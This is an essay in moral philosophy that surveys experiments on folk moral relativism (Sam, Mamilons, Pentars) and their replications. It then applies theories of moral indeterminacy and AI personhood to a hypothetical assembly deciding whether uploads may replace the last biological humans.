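If robots with their own standards replaced humans, a group relativist could hold that the robots were right to approve of this and that humans had been right to condemn it. Many moral philosophers would expect ordinary people to find that absurd, because they think most people believe moral questions have a single correct answer. Early surveys seemed to support them. When Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley told participants that someone else in the study disagreed with them on a moral matter, participants answered 70 per cent of the time that the other person was mistaken.

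Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suspected that people gave such answers because they were thinking of others much like themselves. The researchers compare morality with the seasons. If two Americans disagree about whether January is a winter month, one of them must be wrong, but an American and an Australian could both be right. Someone who questioned only Americans might wrongly conclude that people think the seasons are the same everywhere.

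### Sam, the Mamilons and the Pentars

In the main study, 223 students in introductory philosophy courses at Baruch College in New York read about two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. In each case a classmate thinks the act is wrong and a second person thinks it is permissible. Each student read, at random, about one of three second people:

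- Sam, an ordinary student at the same college who likes football and spending time with friends
- a Mamilon, from an isolated Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture
- a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in love or friendship, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe

The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that, since the two had different judgments, "at least one of them must be wrong". The mean rating was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. The ratings differed significantly across the three groups (F(2, 218) = 20.7, p < .001, η² = .16), and the drops from Sam to the Mamilon (p < .05) and from the Mamilon to the Pentar (p < .01) were also significant. Whether the act was Horace's or Dylan's made no significant difference.

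Five further studies tested other explanations. American students might think it rude to call a foreigner's morals mistaken, so Sarkissian and colleagues repeated the study with 151 students in Singapore and found the same pattern, but much weaker (F(2, 146) = 3.1, p = .05, η² = .04). In the third study, 61 students at the College of Charleston saw all three cases. When people see cases side by side, they often stop treating them differently if they regard the difference as a bias. These students still gave mean ratings of 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7, so they apparently thought the difference was justified.

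In the fourth study, with 118 students, the killer and the stabber were American for half of the students and Algerian for the rest. The agent's nationality had no overall effect, but the identity of the person judging the act still did. This result fits appraiser's-group relativism better than agent's-group relativism. If the agent's standards settled the matter, an American killer would be wrong or not wrong by American standards, even when a Pentar was judging him.

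Students were less relativist about facts than about morality. In the fifth study, 88 students at Duke University read about disagreements between a classmate and a Mamilon. The mean rating was 3.3 when the two disagreed about moral matters, such as robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, but 5.5 when they disagreed about whether pasta grows on trees or Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. The last study, with 90 Duke students, checked whether people took "wrong" to mean "unreasonable". The students were less willing to say that one of the two had to be incorrect in the moral cases (2.9) than in the factual ones (4.7), but more willing to say that one of them lacked a good reason for their belief (4.4 in the moral cases, 3.0 in the factual ones). So they were evidently not just excusing the Mamilon for having had poor evidence.

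A group relativist has a simple explanation of the main result. Sam and the classmate share a set of standards, so one of them has misapplied it, while the Pentar has different standards and can be right by those. Sarkissian and colleagues propose a more psychological explanation, that people become more relativist the more seriously they consider a radically different way of life. Either explanation suggests that people might treat a long succession much as Williams's relativism of distance does. If we disagreed with our grandchildren about replacing humans, they would say that someone must be wrong, but they would become less sure of this with each later generation.

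### Repeating the experiment

Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, organised 20 research teams in eight countries to repeat 40 studies from the field, and about 70 per cent of the results held up. This was one of them. FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, quotes the replicator as having found the same effect in the same direction. (The project's members included Joshua Knobe, one of the original researchers, and several people who later disputed what the result means.)

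Khoo and Knobe (2018), in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, and Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, repeated the comparison with online participants. The table gives mean agreement that at least one of the two individuals who disagree must be wrong, mistaken or incorrect.

| Experiment | Own culture | Remote tribe | Extraterrestrials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkissian and colleagues, main study | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
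| Sarkissian and colleagues, all three cases together | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Khoo and Knobe, first experiment | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Khoo and Knobe, second experiment | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Sousa and colleagues, first study | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The ratings fall in the same order every time, but they fell most in the original study. In the last two rows, even the rating for extraterrestrials is slightly above 4, the middle of the scale. There is therefore stronger evidence that people become less inclined to say someone must be wrong than that most of them become relativists.

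Averages also reveal little about individuals. The standard deviation for the Pentar in the main study was 2.28. It would have been 2 if students had spread their answers evenly over the seven points, so many probably answered near the ends of the scale. Likewise, an average could fall smoothly over a succession even if each person changed their mind abruptly, as long as they did so at different generations.

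### Whether both speakers judged the same act

Sousa and colleagues doubt that participants thought the classmate and the Pentar were judging the same act. The story doesn't say that Dylan's victim was unwilling. Participants might suppose that the Mamilon took the stabbing for a ritual, or that the Pentar didn't know that stabbing hurts. Someone who thinks this can say that both judgments are correct without being a relativist, because they are about different acts.

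To check, they asked 615 American adults what they had assumed. Participants were much less inclined to assume that the second person understood people's aversion to being harmed when that person was a Mamilon (4.5 out of 7) or a Pentar (3.4) than when he was an American (5.7). Those who did assume it were more likely to say that someone must be wrong. But these assumptions explain only part of the result. Ratings were 0.9 points lower for the Mamilon than for the American and 1.5 points lower for the Pentar, and statistically adjusting for two of the assumptions only reduced these gaps to 0.72 and 1.11. Sousa and colleagues suggest that other misunderstandings not included in the adjustment might account for some of the rest.

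They then rewrote the stories so that the stabbing victim was an innocent person stabbed "against their will" and the murdered child was healthy. Participants could answer that only the person who condemned the act was correct, that both were correct, or that there was no truth of the matter. In a further study, they used only the stabbing story and varied whether the Pentar had human feelings and whether it understood that humans dislike being stabbed because it hurts.

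| Person who thinks the act is not wrong | Only the other is correct | Both are correct | No truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| American student | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Mamilon | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| Pentar without human feelings | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Pentar with human feelings who understands | 74% | 6% | 19% |
| Pentar without human feelings who understands | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Pentar without human feelings who doesn't understand | 48% | 34% | 18% |

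Once the Pentar understood what stabbing does to people, at least 70 per cent of participants thought the Pentar was simply mistaken. This seriously challenges the original interpretation. But Sousa and colleagues combine the last two answers in their analysis. If we separate them, 23 per cent of participants gave the relativist answer when the Pentar understood but lacked human feelings, compared with 6 per cent when it understood and had them. An alien psychology may therefore encourage relativism in some people even when the alien understands what stabbing does.

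Their own hypothesis is that people regard a harmful act as objectively wrong if they see it as unjust. In another study, 254 adults considered a story about Baako, a Mamilon who suffocates his child, which his tribe permits. An outsider says this is wrong whatever any culture's norms are. When the child was healthy and Baako merely found it unattractive, 92 per cent of participants agreed with the outsider, but only 37 per cent did when the child had a deadly, contagious disease.

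Successors who descend from humans would presumably know that people don't want to be killed, so they would be more like the Pentar who understands. If Sousa and colleagues are right, most people would call such successors mistaken if they approved of killing the remaining humans for their land. It is harder to predict what people would say if humans died out by having fewer children than uploads, since many might see no injustice in that. Sousa and colleagues point out that they tested only a few acts, on Americans recruited online. They also note that they changed several details at once, so they can't say which change made the difference.

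### Disagreeing without anyone being wrong

Khoo and Knobe call two claims exclusionary if at least one of them has to be false. Philosophers often infer that opposite moral claims are exclusionary from the disagreement between people who make them. To test this inference with the same stories, Khoo and Knobe had a character called Jim overhear someone say that Dylan did nothing wrong, and reply, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong."

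Of 248 participants, some rated whether at least one of the two had to be incorrect, and the others rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to say "No". Agreement that someone was incorrect fell with distance, as before, but agreement that Jim could say "No" stayed high, at 5.6 for the American, 5.0 for the tribe member and 5.4 for the extraterrestrial. In a second experiment with 521 people, Khoo and Knobe asked directly whether the two disagreed, and the mean ratings were 6.0, 5.8 and 5.8. In a third experiment, the extraterrestrial instead made a false claim about Napoleon and a helicopter, and people thought both that Jim should reject it and that someone was incorrect.

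They explain this by what people do when they make moral claims. If Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally says "No, let's get a beer", neither has said anything false, but they disagree because their proposals are incompatible. Similarly, someone who calls Dylan's act wrong is partly proposing norms to live by. A relativist could apply this to the population that split into uploads and biological people. Even if each half speaks truly about covering the farmland with solar panels, they still disagree about what to do. The biological half can therefore sensibly say "No", though this account doesn't give the uploads a reason to listen.

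Beebe (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, argues that most surveys in this field measure only whether people think two judgments cannot both be correct, not whether they believe in objective moral truth. In the United States, someone who thinks people should drive on the left is mistaken, but only because of a convention. A committed relativist would also say that either the classmate or Sam must be wrong, since they share a culture. The rating of 5.4 for Sam is therefore no evidence of objectivism. However, the lower ratings for the Mamilon and the Pentar are still hard to explain if people think moral truth is the same for everyone.

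Beebe thinks the best explanation of these results is a relativism on which "wrong" changes its content with the speaker's standards, as "I" changes with the speaker. The results fit MacFarlane's assessor-based version less well, because the assessors here were the participants, whose own culture firmly condemns stabbing strangers. On his version, they should have said that the Pentar was wrong, just as they said Sam was. This argument assumes that participants thought everyone was judging the same act, which Sousa and colleagues dispute.

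Beebe adds that when speakers share too few norms, their judgments may have no determinate content, and so be neither true nor false. Someone who denies that either speaker "must be wrong" might mean this, or might mean that both are right. The difference matters greatly to a group relativist, but we can't tell from answers to the original question which one people mean.

### A test of the gradual case

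Sam, the Mamilons and the Pentars are three separate cases, not stages of one gradual change. They differ in upbringing, values and psychology simultaneously, and neither the Mamilons nor the Pentars descend from the participants' community. Participants also never said whom they counted as "us". They may have thought the Mamilon belonged to a wider human community but had different standards. Distance alone is also not always enough to produce relativist answers. In an earlier survey by Shaun Nichols, whose wording Beebe reproduces, two men from different cultures disagreed about hitting people for no reason, and about 78 per cent of participants said one was right and the other wrong. That survey barely described the cultures, whereas Sarkissian and colleagues described theirs as vividly as they could.

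Even a perfect survey would not settle whether relativism is true. Khoo and Knobe imagine researchers asking whether two people in different places could both be right if one says "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second" and the other denies it. Researchers might learn from the answers how English speakers use "here", but participants could be wrong about physics. Similarly, surveys are relevant to Harman's thesis about what moral judgments mean, but they can't show that moral facts depend on a group.

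Researchers could directly test whether descent matters, or only resemblance, by describing eleven groups that change in equal steps from present humans to machines with the psychology of Pentars. Half of the participants would read that the groups are successive generations, each of which brought up the next. The rest would read that they are unrelated peoples with exactly the same traits. If only resemblance matters, both halves should answer alike. If descent matters, participants should be more willing to say that someone must be wrong in a moral disagreement with a remote group when that group descends from humans.

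At each stage, a present-day human would condemn an act and a member of the later generation would approve of it. The acts would include a killing that the victim plainly didn't want and a peaceful replacement of humans. Participants would read that the later speaker understood all the relevant facts. They would then choose whether one speaker was mistaken, both were correct, or there was no definite answer, with "I don't know" as a separate option. It would also be useful to ask a question from Jennifer Wright's 2018 survey, which Beebe considers the best direct measure of objectivism. It asks whether an act's wrongness depends on an individual's attitudes, a community's attitudes, or the act itself, whatever anyone thinks.

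Participants would also judge whether each generation should help decide what counts as wrong for "us" and, separately, whether its suffering matters. Half would answer these questions before the moral ones and half afterwards, in case thinking about membership changes their moral answers.

Some participants would go through the series forwards and others backwards, because Raffman's account predicts that the two groups would switch answers at different points. Others would see only one generation, to show whether the intermediate steps make a difference. The researchers would need to plot each person's answers separately. If many people chose "no definite answer" for the same middle generations whose membership they found unclear, this would be some evidence that they treat the moral verdict as indeterminate because it is unclear who belongs.

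## Deciding on replacement while it is unsettled who belongs

An assembly might have to decide whether to let uploads replace the last biological humans. This would be wrong by the standards of the humans alone, but not by those of a wider community that includes hybrids and uploads. As in the society of 1,000, it is indeterminate which of these communities "us" refers to. The members would still have to vote, even though a theory of vagueness might explain why they hesitate.

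### A promise that may not have been a promise

The philosopher J. Robert G. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, asks what people should do in such situations. (He is not the Bernard Williams who defended the relativism of distance.) His main example adapts one by Michael Smith and Frank Jackson. At a party, a man tells Mary he will vote for her as party president, and later learns that her rival Fred has much better policies. He ought to vote for Mary if he promised to, and for Fred if he didn't. In Smith and Jackson's version, he can't quite remember whether he promised. In Williams's version, he remembers every word, but his words were ambiguous, and he was neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough.

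The forgetful man does not know a fact, so he could ask other guests what they heard, and he might hope to learn that he never promised. The man who remembers everything has nothing left to find out, so it would be odd for him to look for evidence or hope for a particular answer. The assembly is like the second man, because its members may know how the hybrids and uploads think, who brought them up and what they want, and still be unable to say whether they belong.

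Epistemicists would treat the two men alike, because they think there is a hidden fact in both cases. The assembly could then weigh the chance that replacement is wrong like any other risk. Williams mentions a difficulty for this approach from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose someone is torn between giving a bag of goods to an arts charity and giving it to a charity for homeless people. If she were merely uncertain which was better, and the two were exactly balanced, an extra penny for one of them should settle the matter, but it doesn't. Similarly, if the assembly were torn over replacement, an offer of slightly cheaper electricity would hardly settle its vote.

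Williams himself proposes that people may choose any option that is not determinately wrong. The man may vote for either candidate, but he can't simply pick one, as he might pick one of two equally good cakes. He has to decide whether what he said was a promise, and resolve to treat similar remarks the same way in future. Williams defends this by arguing that no one is in a position to criticise the man. Anyone who blames him for voting for Fred has to assume that he promised, which is as groundless as his own judgment that he didn't. A critic who takes no view on whether he promised has nothing to blame him for.

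By the same reasoning, the assembly may allow replacement if it goes on treating uploads as members in later votes, or refuse it if it goes on treating them as outsiders. But this defence works less well for a group relativist. The last humans can complain that replacement is wrong by human standards without taking a view on whom "us" covers. Their complaint is determinately true, and the assembly can answer only that human standards may not be the ones that count.

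Williams accepts that groundless judgments should make people uneasy. Someone who makes one could easily have made the opposite one, and so could easily have done what he now considers wrong. His act may still be right, just as an unreliable coffee machine can make great coffee, but Williams thinks a good person avoids deciding this way if he can, and so will take a determinately permissible option if there is one.

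This settles the easiest version of the assembly's problem. If the wider community's standards permit replacement but don't require it, refusing is permissible on every admissible boundary, so the assembly should refuse. The problem is harder if the wider community's standards require replacement, perhaps because the uploads cannot survive without the land that feeds the humans. Then whatever the assembly does is wrong on some admissible boundary.

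### Two defensible votes and an indefensible result

A series of choices can be impermissible even when each choice is permissible on its own. Williams (2014) illustrates this in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* with the Cabinet, an imaginary machine he takes from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Alpha enters the Cabinet and Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Before Alpha enters, a broker offers him an investment that costs $100 and will pay Omega thousands. Alpha cares only about himself, so he should invest if he will be Omega and spend the money on a last party if he won't. Neither choice is determinately mistaken, so he may make either.

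Suppose Alpha invests. The broker then offers to return half the money if Alpha cancels the contract. This is a good deal if Alpha isn't Omega, so it seems he may accept this offer too. But then he has lost 50 dollars and gained nothing, whether or not he is Omega.

An assembly could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose the uploads need a data centre on the humans' farmland, and the numbers below show how good each outcome is by each community's standards.

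| What the assembly does | By the humans' standards | By the wider community's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the farmland | 10 | 0 |
| Converts the farmland and finishes the data centre | 0 | 10 |
| Converts the farmland, then abandons the data centre and restores half the land | 5 | −5 |

By the wider community's standards, the assembly should convert the farmland, and it does. A year later a new majority considers only the humans' standards and abandons the data centre, because by those standards abandoning it scores 5 and keeping it scores 0. Each vote was right on some admissible way of drawing the boundary. Yet by both communities' standards the result is 5 points worse than keeping the farmland, so nobody in either community could defend it.

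Williams's remedy is to judge whole courses of action and to keep a record of the boundaries that have not been ruled out. When someone does what is permissible on some boundaries but not on others, he rules out the others, and his later actions must be permissible on a boundary that remains. If Alpha has invested, he must refuse to cancel, and if the assembly has converted the farmland, it must finish the data centre.

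Sticking to the first decision prevents the pointless loss, but it gives the first vote great authority. Alpha risks only his own money by sticking to his investment, whereas the humans lose everything if the assembly sticks to its decision, although abandoning the data centre would have saved half their land. They would hardly accept consistency as a reason to complete their replacement, especially if the first vote chose arbitrarily between two boundaries. A later majority might also sincerely believe that the earlier one was wrong, which is different from wavering.

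### Any boundary, or all of them

The most permissive policy is to act on any admissible boundary, as long as later decisions are consistent with earlier ones. In his 2014 paper, Williams adds that the choice should be random, with each option's chance equal to the share of boundaries on which it is best. If 65 per cent of the boundaries forbade replacement and the rest required it, there would be a 35 per cent chance that the assembly would allow the uploads to replace the humans.

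Choosing at random, in Williams's sense, differs from deciding to flip a coin. By the humans' standards, a lottery that might lead to replacement is worse than refusing, and by the wider community's standards it is worse than approving, so a motion to draw lots would be wrong wherever the boundary of "us" is drawn. One person can perhaps choose at random just by having no settled disposition beforehand, but it is hard to see how an assembly could do so without holding a lottery.

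Perhaps the assembly could admit borderline people one at a time. Suppose there are 99 of them, ranked from most to least like the clear members, so that the boundary could fall in 100 places. If the assembly chooses among these places at random and stays consistent, the person ranked first has a 99 in 100 chance of admission. Once it has admitted the first 90, the next person has a 9 in 10 chance, although she would have had only a 9 in 100 chance if she had applied before anyone else. Williams uses the same calculation, for colour patches that range from red to orange, to explain why people who have called one patch red feel pressure to call the next one red.

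The pressure does not make a wide boundary more likely overall, because the assembly has only a 1 in 10 chance of admitting the first 90. But anyone who joined the assembly after those admissions would find many precedents for admitting the next upload. If the applicants had come in the opposite order, the new member would have found many refusals instead. In both cases, the precedents would reflect only the luck of earlier choices.

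The permissive policy also has trouble with waiting, as the philosopher Adam Elga pointed out to Williams. Suppose that waiting a year would make every outcome in the table 1 point better. If the assembly thinks it is equally likely to keep the farmland or finish the data centre next year, waiting is worth 6 by either community's standards. Deciding now to keep the farmland is worth 10 by the humans' standards, and deciding now to finish the data centre is worth 10 by the wider community's. So waiting is not the best option on any boundary, even though either choice would be better made next year than now.

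One of Williams's answers is to count plans as options. By the humans' standards, "wait, then keep the farmland" is worth 11, which is better than keeping it now. He concedes that ordinary people cannot make plans for every contingency. An assembly also usually can't bind its successors, so the members who want to keep the farmland may reasonably prefer to vote today.

A more cautious policy is to do only what is permissible on every admissible boundary. Williams notes that someone might defend a policy like this by extending moral safety, the idea that if it is wrong to bring about an outcome, it may also be wrong to risk bringing it about. On the extended version, it is perhaps also wrong to act when it is indeterminate whether the act brings about that outcome. The policy suits the easy version of the assembly's problem particularly well, because the assembly can reverse a refusal later,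 but nobody can undo the replacement of the last humans.

In the hard version, the policy forbids every option. Williams objects to theories with this consequence because people who have to choose need advice they can follow, and the assembly cannot follow the advice to "do neither." Whether refusing both options avoids a choice depends on what happens by default. If humans are dying out because they have few children, an assembly that does nothing lets uploads replace them, and preventing this would require a vote to spend money on human families.

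The assembly could instead choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree. Williams considers this the best approach for people who think that truth comes in degrees. If replacement is wrong under 65 per cent of the possible boundaries and refusal is wrong under the other 35 per cent, the assembly should always refuse. This is less arbitrary than a random choice, but it requires counting or weighing the boundaries, and the two communities might well disagree about how to do this.

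The assembly could also adopt a code for treating borderline cases. Williams gives the example of a bower bird that values blue things. It can peck right to make one blue thing, or left to make two borderline blue things. If it counts only definitely blue things, it should peck right. If it counts each borderline thing as 0.6 of a blue thing, it should peck left, because 1.2 is more than 1. Similarly, the assembly would have a clear answer if its code counted only definite members. But a code that excluded everyone whose membership was in doubt would give the humans all they wanted, so hybrids and uploads would question who had chosen it.

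### Settling the boundary by decision

The assembly might replace the vague boundary with a precise one, as laws often do. Many countries set the age of adulthood at 18, though few people think childhood ends on a particular birthday. An arbitrary line is easier to accept for adulthood than for membership of the community, because nearly every child eventually reaches 18, whereas an upload left just outside might stay there for ever.

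In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that communities have always settled such questions by decision. They write about long-running AI agents, not uploads. In their view, personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers, usually to solve a practical problem, rather than a property that philosophers or scientists could discover. They add that the community can grant the parts separately.

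Two of the examples Leibo and colleagues give come from outside AI. In maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage, because the owner may be far away or hidden behind shell companies. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in recognition of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Nobody had to show that the ship or the river was conscious before the law gave the ship responsibilities and gave people a duty to care for the river. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a community could similarly make an AI system with no living owner liable for harm without giving it a vote, which they call "sanctionability without suffrage".

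This gives the assembly more choices than admitting or excluding uploads. It could protect them from deletion, let them own property and make contracts, and hold them responsible for damage, while humans alone decided whether uploads could take over the farmland. Many disputes about membership might disappear, because uploads may want security more than a vote, but the disagreement about replacement would remain. If uploads have no say in it, the assembly has treated them as outsiders on the question for which their membership matters.

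It is also unclear whether a vote can change whose standards determine what is wrong. If recognition makes someone a member, as Leibo and colleagues think, a sincere decision to admit uploads could make them members, much as naturalisation makes a foreigner a citizen. If membership depends on needing the same moral code, as Copp thinks, a vote cannot make uploads members, because it cannot change what they need. Even on Leibo and colleagues' view, passing a law is not enough. They distinguish explicit norms, which legislators can change deliberately, from the implicit norms by which people habitually treat others as persons, which usually change more slowly. An assembly could therefore declare uploads full members while people still treated them as machines.

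Leibo and colleagues also worry about the effect on humans. People have often justified exploiting others by denying that they were full persons, but extending personhood to machines could also do harm, by diluting the special status of human beings. One danger is that people gradually hand over their lives to AI assistants, which first manage their schedules, then write their emails and finally suggest their goals. Another is that poor people might sell their biometric credentials to AI systems that use them to pass as human, which could make others doubt whether poor people are authentic.

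If humans condemn replacement partly because they regard human beings as special, admitting uploads to the assembly could weaken that belief, even among the humans. A decision meant to concern only membership might then make replacement permissible by the humans' own standards. This is a reason to grant uploads rights without yet granting them a say over replacement. But it is not a neutral reason, since uploads might welcome a decline in humans' special status.

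### By whose standards?

Whether uploads should have a say is a moral question, so a group relativist has to say which group's standards determine the answer. If she names a group, someone can ask why that group should decide, which seems to be another moral question. This regress differs from the familiar demand that a relativist specify a group, because here each answer raises the same demand again.

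A relativist might say that membership is not a moral question and depends only on facts about upbringing or needs, but several groups may fit those facts equally well. She could also let each group decide its own membership, which leaves four possibilities.

| Should uploads have a say, by the humans' standards? | By the wider community's standards? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both support the wide boundary |
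| No | No | Both support the narrow boundary |
| No | Yes | Each community's standards support its own boundary |
| Yes | No | Each community's standards support the other's boundary |

The third row is probably the most realistic, and it leaves the question unresolved. The fourth is stranger, but it could happen if humans were generous and wanted the wider community to decide, while most hybrids and uploads thought that humans alone should decide on their own replacement. A relativist who starts with the humans' standards would then have to switch to the wider community's, and by those standards she would have to switch back.

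Perhaps the present speakers' standards should determine who belongs. This fits the usual reading of "wrong for us" and resembles how legal systems stop a similar regress. Leibo and colleagues cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished rules about how to behave from rules about who counts as a legislator and how a law becomes valid. The assembly presumably has rules of the second kind that determine who may vote.

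Such rules can determine whose vote is legally valid, but the relativist needs to know who the present speakers are. If she means everyone who speaks in the assembly, they include hybrids and uploads, and she has already assumed an answer about who belongs. If she means people who lived before uploads existed, they clearly belonged to the community, but they may have had no settled view about uploads. Their authority would also be limited, because if their standards implied that uploads should have a say, the wider community would take over from them and could draw the next boundary itself, much as the existing members do in Hibbard's procedure.

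The relativist could instead consult every candidate group and accept a boundary only if they all support it. This is fair to both communities, but it gives a determinate answer in only the first two of the table's four rows. It also requires a list of candidates. A faction of uploads might propose a community of uploads alone, whose standards exclude humans. If that community counted as a candidate, it could block every boundary that included humans. There are good reasons to leave this faction off the list, but the relativist would have to say by whose standards those reasons are good.

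She might accept that the question has no determinate answer. This position is consistent and may be the most honest one. Nobody thinks ethics is refuted because it is indeterminate whether the man at the party made a promise. She could then let the assembly follow Williams's rule that it may do whatever is not determinately wrong.

But this rule is also a moral claim, so the relativist has to ask whose standards make it true. The humans would probably prefer a stricter rule, under which nobody may replace them unless doing so is determinately permissible, while the uploads might prefer Williams's. If so, it is indeterminate both whether replacement is wrong and what the assembly may do when that is indeterminate. An objectivist can avoid this second indeterminacy by holding that one of the rules is correct regardless of who accepts it.

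### An expressivist alternative

Expressivists think that moral judgments express practical attitudes, such as disapproval or plans, and do not primarily describe facts. On this view, someone who says that replacement is wrong is expressing disapproval of it, not reporting what any group's standards imply, so her judgment makes sense even if she hasn't identified a group.

In *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, Gamester (2025) argues that expressivists nonetheless have trouble explaining vagueness. Many hold that calling a moral claim true is just another way of making it. Supervaluationists can answer Williamson's objection by giving up the principle that "replacement is wrong" is true if and only if replacement is wrong. These expressivists can't give it up, so they can't say that borderline moral claims are neither true nor false.

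Gamester's solution is to ask what it is to think that a moral matter is indeterminate, rather than what its indeterminacy consists in. On his view, someone who thinks so believes that the facts don't warrant a verdict either way. This differs from ignorance. If Batman doesn't know whether Joker's button is connected to explosives, he can't tell whether it would be wrong for Joker to press it, but the facts, which he doesn't know, do warrant a verdict. In Schoenfield's case of Darryl, who looks away from his daughter for about 30 seconds, no further fact about the park would help settle whether that was wrong.

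Gamester regards a judgment of indeterminacy as itself a moral judgment, because what the facts warrant depends on which moral principles are correct. He imagines Fran, who thinks the freedom children gain when nobody is watching is well worth the extra risk, so she finds it clear that Darryl may look away for 30 seconds. People who consider the matter indeterminate think her principles are mistaken, not that she has misunderstood the word "permissible".

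On this account, a member of the assembly who calls replacement indeterminate has considered what everyone wants, needs and stands to lose, and thinks that the correct principles support neither answer. Another member may think that nobody's approval could justify taking the humans' land, and so find replacement clearly wrong even if she has no idea whether uploads are members. Uncertainty about "us" makes her verdict uncertain only if her own principles make that verdict depend on who is a member.

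The expressivist can also say more briefly whose standards apply. Anyone who asks whether uploads should have a say has to answer by her own moral judgments, because she has no others to think with. Following the expressivist Simon Blackburn, Gamester holds that people can assess any particular moral judgment only by relying on other moral judgments. This reasoning is circular in a way, but it is one person's attempt to make her own views fit together, so she does not have to identify a group first.

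A group relativist could object that this merely replaces the group with an individual. An expressivist can reply that the individual's attitudes don't make her judgment true. She can admit that she may be mistaken and disagree with an upload who approves of replacement, whereas the relativist may have to say that both are right.

Gamester proposes a general test for determinacy, which he expects some expressivists to resist. On this test, a moral claim holds determinately if it is the only stable verdict that any reasonable inquirer could in principle reach through moral inquiry. If equally careful inquiry always led humans to condemn replacement and uploads to approve of it, and both were reasonable, it would be indeterminate whether replacement was wrong. The expressivist must therefore still decide who belongs, in this case whether uploads can be reasonable inquirers. At least the answer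 depends on how well uploads think about moral questions and not on their ancestry or what their minds run on.
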